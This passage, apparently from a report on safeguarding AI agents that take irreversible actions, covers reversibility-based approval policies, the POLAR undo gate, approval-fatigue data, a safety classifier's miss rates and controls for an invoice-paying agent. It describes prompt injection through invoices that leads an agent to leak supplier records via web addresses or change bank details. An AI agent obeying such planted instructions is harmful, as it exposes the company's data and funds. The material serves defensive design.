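Rewinding can cause a second mistake, because the restored agent may send the email again. AgentRewind does not repeat the steps before the checkpoint, but the new attempt could repeat anything the agent did after the checkpoint. The agent's summary might prevent this if it mentions the email. Keeping a separate record of irreversible effects and checking it before each new action is more dependable. Waghmare and Sufi describe a tool called ACRFence that does this.

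### Requiring approval according to reversibility

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by deciding beforehand which actions an agent may take alone. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy for their five classes of action. The agent takes harmless and restorable actions without asking, and reports the restorable ones afterwards. It asks before a compensable action unless the cost fits an already approved budget, and always asks before an action that is hard to recover. It never takes an irreversible action on its own, although a person may authorise one.

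The researchers' replay of 2,158 recorded runs shows both the value of checking web visits and how often such a policy would interrupt people. They could trace 29 of the 47 successful attacks to a single action.

| When the agent has to ask | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
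| According to reversibility and whether it has already read data | 29 | 1,904 |

The reversibility guard did not reduce the number of requests. In 1,196 of the 1,209 normal runs, it made the same number of requests as the write rule, about 1.6 per run on average. Of the 770 normal runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request under the guard, compared with 118 under the write rule.

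Saving a copy before file edits removed only one approval request from the normal runs. Most of the writes in these tests were probably bookings, payments and messages, which also need approval. Saving copies might help more with an agent that mainly edits files. Requesting approval only for high-severity actions cut the requests by 43% but missed 20 of the 29 attack actions.

The 29 out of 29 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 29 runs were a random sample, a guard that missed 10% of attacks would still get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts. They were not a random sample, because the researchers left out the 18 successful attacks they could not trace to one action. The replay also involved no live agent, and nobody approved or refused anything, so it could not show whether an agent would have tried something else after a refusal.

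Whether an agent asks before using a tool also depends on who classifies the tool. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own labels with the hints that developers attach to tools, and the two led to different decisions for 61 of 481 tools. The hints would have let 20 tools run that the labels stopped, and stopped 41 that the labels let run.

### Searching for a way back

POLAR, Kang and colleagues' system, looks for an undo procedure before each tool call. Somebody first writes down how to undo each tool's effect and rates their confidence in that entry with a weight between 0 and 1. An exact undo scores its full weight. An undo that works only under some condition, such as a free cancellation period, scores its full weight if current records show that the condition holds and zero otherwise. Compensation that loses something scores its weight multiplied by one minus the loss. An action that permanently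 uses something up, or has an effect outside the system, scores zero.

Suppose an agent tries to book a flight that it could cancel for a fee. If the weight is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80, so it allows this booking. With a larger fee and a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the booking. A series of calls gets the score of its least reversible step, so one irreversible step blocks the whole series.

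Kang and colleagues ran up to 150 simulated tasks for each combination of model and business. A score of 1 would mean that the agent completed every task correctly. These are four of the six models:

| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, POLAR | Shop, no gate | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
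| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

POLAR improved the score in eight of the 18 combinations. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, while the two strongest scored worse there and lost even more on the shop tasks. A likely explanation is that weak agents make so many wrong bookings that blocking some of them helps, whereas blocking a strong agent is more likely to prevent a correct action. Kang and colleagues consider this possible but unproven.

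POLAR checks whether an action can be undone, but not whether the customer wants it. A shop's customers often want actions that are hard to reverse, and refusing outright fails them. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the customer to confirm, but they have no verified comparison of its results. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm either version would prevent. POLAR would be more useful for choosing which actions to ask a person about than for refusing them.

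### Approval fatigue

All these rules assume that whoever approves a request reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests they see. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is expected. To test whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

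The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than people on real projects. Anthropic was also comparing approval with its own product. The fall from 17% to 5% is still good evidence of fatigue, and even 17% is a poor rate.

Some users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In an earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

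Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still supervising, but now by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This is sensible for file edits, because the user can undo whatever happened before she stepped in. It doesn't work for a wire transfer or an email, which may be final before she has read what the agent is doing.

In Anthropic's "auto mode", a classifier model reviews the requests instead and blocks those it considers irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed the testers, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. After improvements, it missed 7% in a separate test with attacks designed to fool it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

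That advice makes sense only if people receive few requests. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of requests to approve a single command but 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work. Users may often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger, but the rejections show that people read plans. An organisation can therefore ask a person to approve one plan for the whole job, stating for example which suppliers the agent will pay and how much in total, and require separate approval only for actions outside that plan.

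### Caps, approved recipients and second approvers

Some controls, such as spending limits, reduce the loss even when nobody is watching. The company should therefore set its spending limits at an amount it can afford to lose.

A list of approved recipients stops an agent from paying a stranger, even if a forged invoice deceives it. But if the agent can add a supplier or edit a supplier's bank details, an attacker needs only to persuade it to do that first, and the payment that follows looks normal. The agent should therefore be able to propose changes to the list but not make them.

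A second approver adds less protection than it seems if both people do the same check. If each would stop 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, together they would stop about 25%. But their mistakes may well be correlated, since each can assume that the other has looked carefully. Three people reviewed Citibank's Revlon payments, and none stopped the mistake. A second approver helps more by checking different evidence, for example by phoning the supplier while the first compares the invoice with the purchase order.

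### Controls for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company's agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices a month and pays most of them over the ACH network. Staff review the payment queue every morning and reconcile the bank account on Tuesdays and Fridays. If a payment doesn't reach a supplier, the supplier usually complains after about 30 days. These figures are invented, but the payment windows come from the actual rules.

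| What the agent does | Reversal window | Detection lag | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records an invoice in the company's ledger | Until the month's accounts close | Up to four days | None beforehand; the software keeps the old entry |
| Queues a payment | Until the payment leaves | Up to 24 hours | Hold each payment for 24 hours |
| Pays an approved supplier twice by ACH | Five banking days after settlement | Up to three banking days | Twice-weekly reconciliation and a daily limit on the total |
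| Changes a supplier's bank details | Until the next payment to that supplier | About 30 days | An employee phones the supplier before the change takes effect |
| Pays by wire or instant transfer | None once the recipient's bank accepts | Up to three banking days | The agent prepares the payment and an employee sends it |
| Buys data with stablecoins | None once confirmed | Up to four days | Caps of $1 per purchase and $20 a day |
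| Emails a supplier about a payment | None once sent | Unknown, since the supplier may say nothing | Standard wording, sent only to the address on file |

Staff may catch a duplicate ACH payment in the queue the next morning. If they miss it, the reconciliation finds it with at least two banking days left to send a reversal.

Changed bank details can't be handled this way. The mistake comes to light after about 30 days, when the window for reversing the first payment has long closed, and no supplier would accept a 30-day hold on every payment. The company therefore has to prevent the mistake. The employee should call the supplier at the number already on file, because a number on a forged invoice would reach the forger.

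The company accepts some loss on the stablecoin purchases. At $20 a day, the agent can lose at most $600 in a 30-day month, and having an employee check every purchase of a few cents could easily cost more. The company may never learn of a mistake in an email, so it uses standard wording to limit what the agent can disclose by accident, though staff then have to write any unusual reply.

Invoices come from outsiders, so any of them could contain planted instructions telling the agent to leak the supplier records through a web address. The payment controls would not detect this, so the agent also needs Waghmare and Sufi's rule on web visits.

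These controls require few decisions from staff. If 40 invoices a month involve a new supplier or new bank details and 10 require a wire, employees make 50 decisions a month, or two or three per working day. Approving every payment would mean about 48 decisions a day, close to the number at which Anthropic's testers stopped one dangerous command in 20. At ten minutes each, the 40 phone calls would take nearly seven hours a month.
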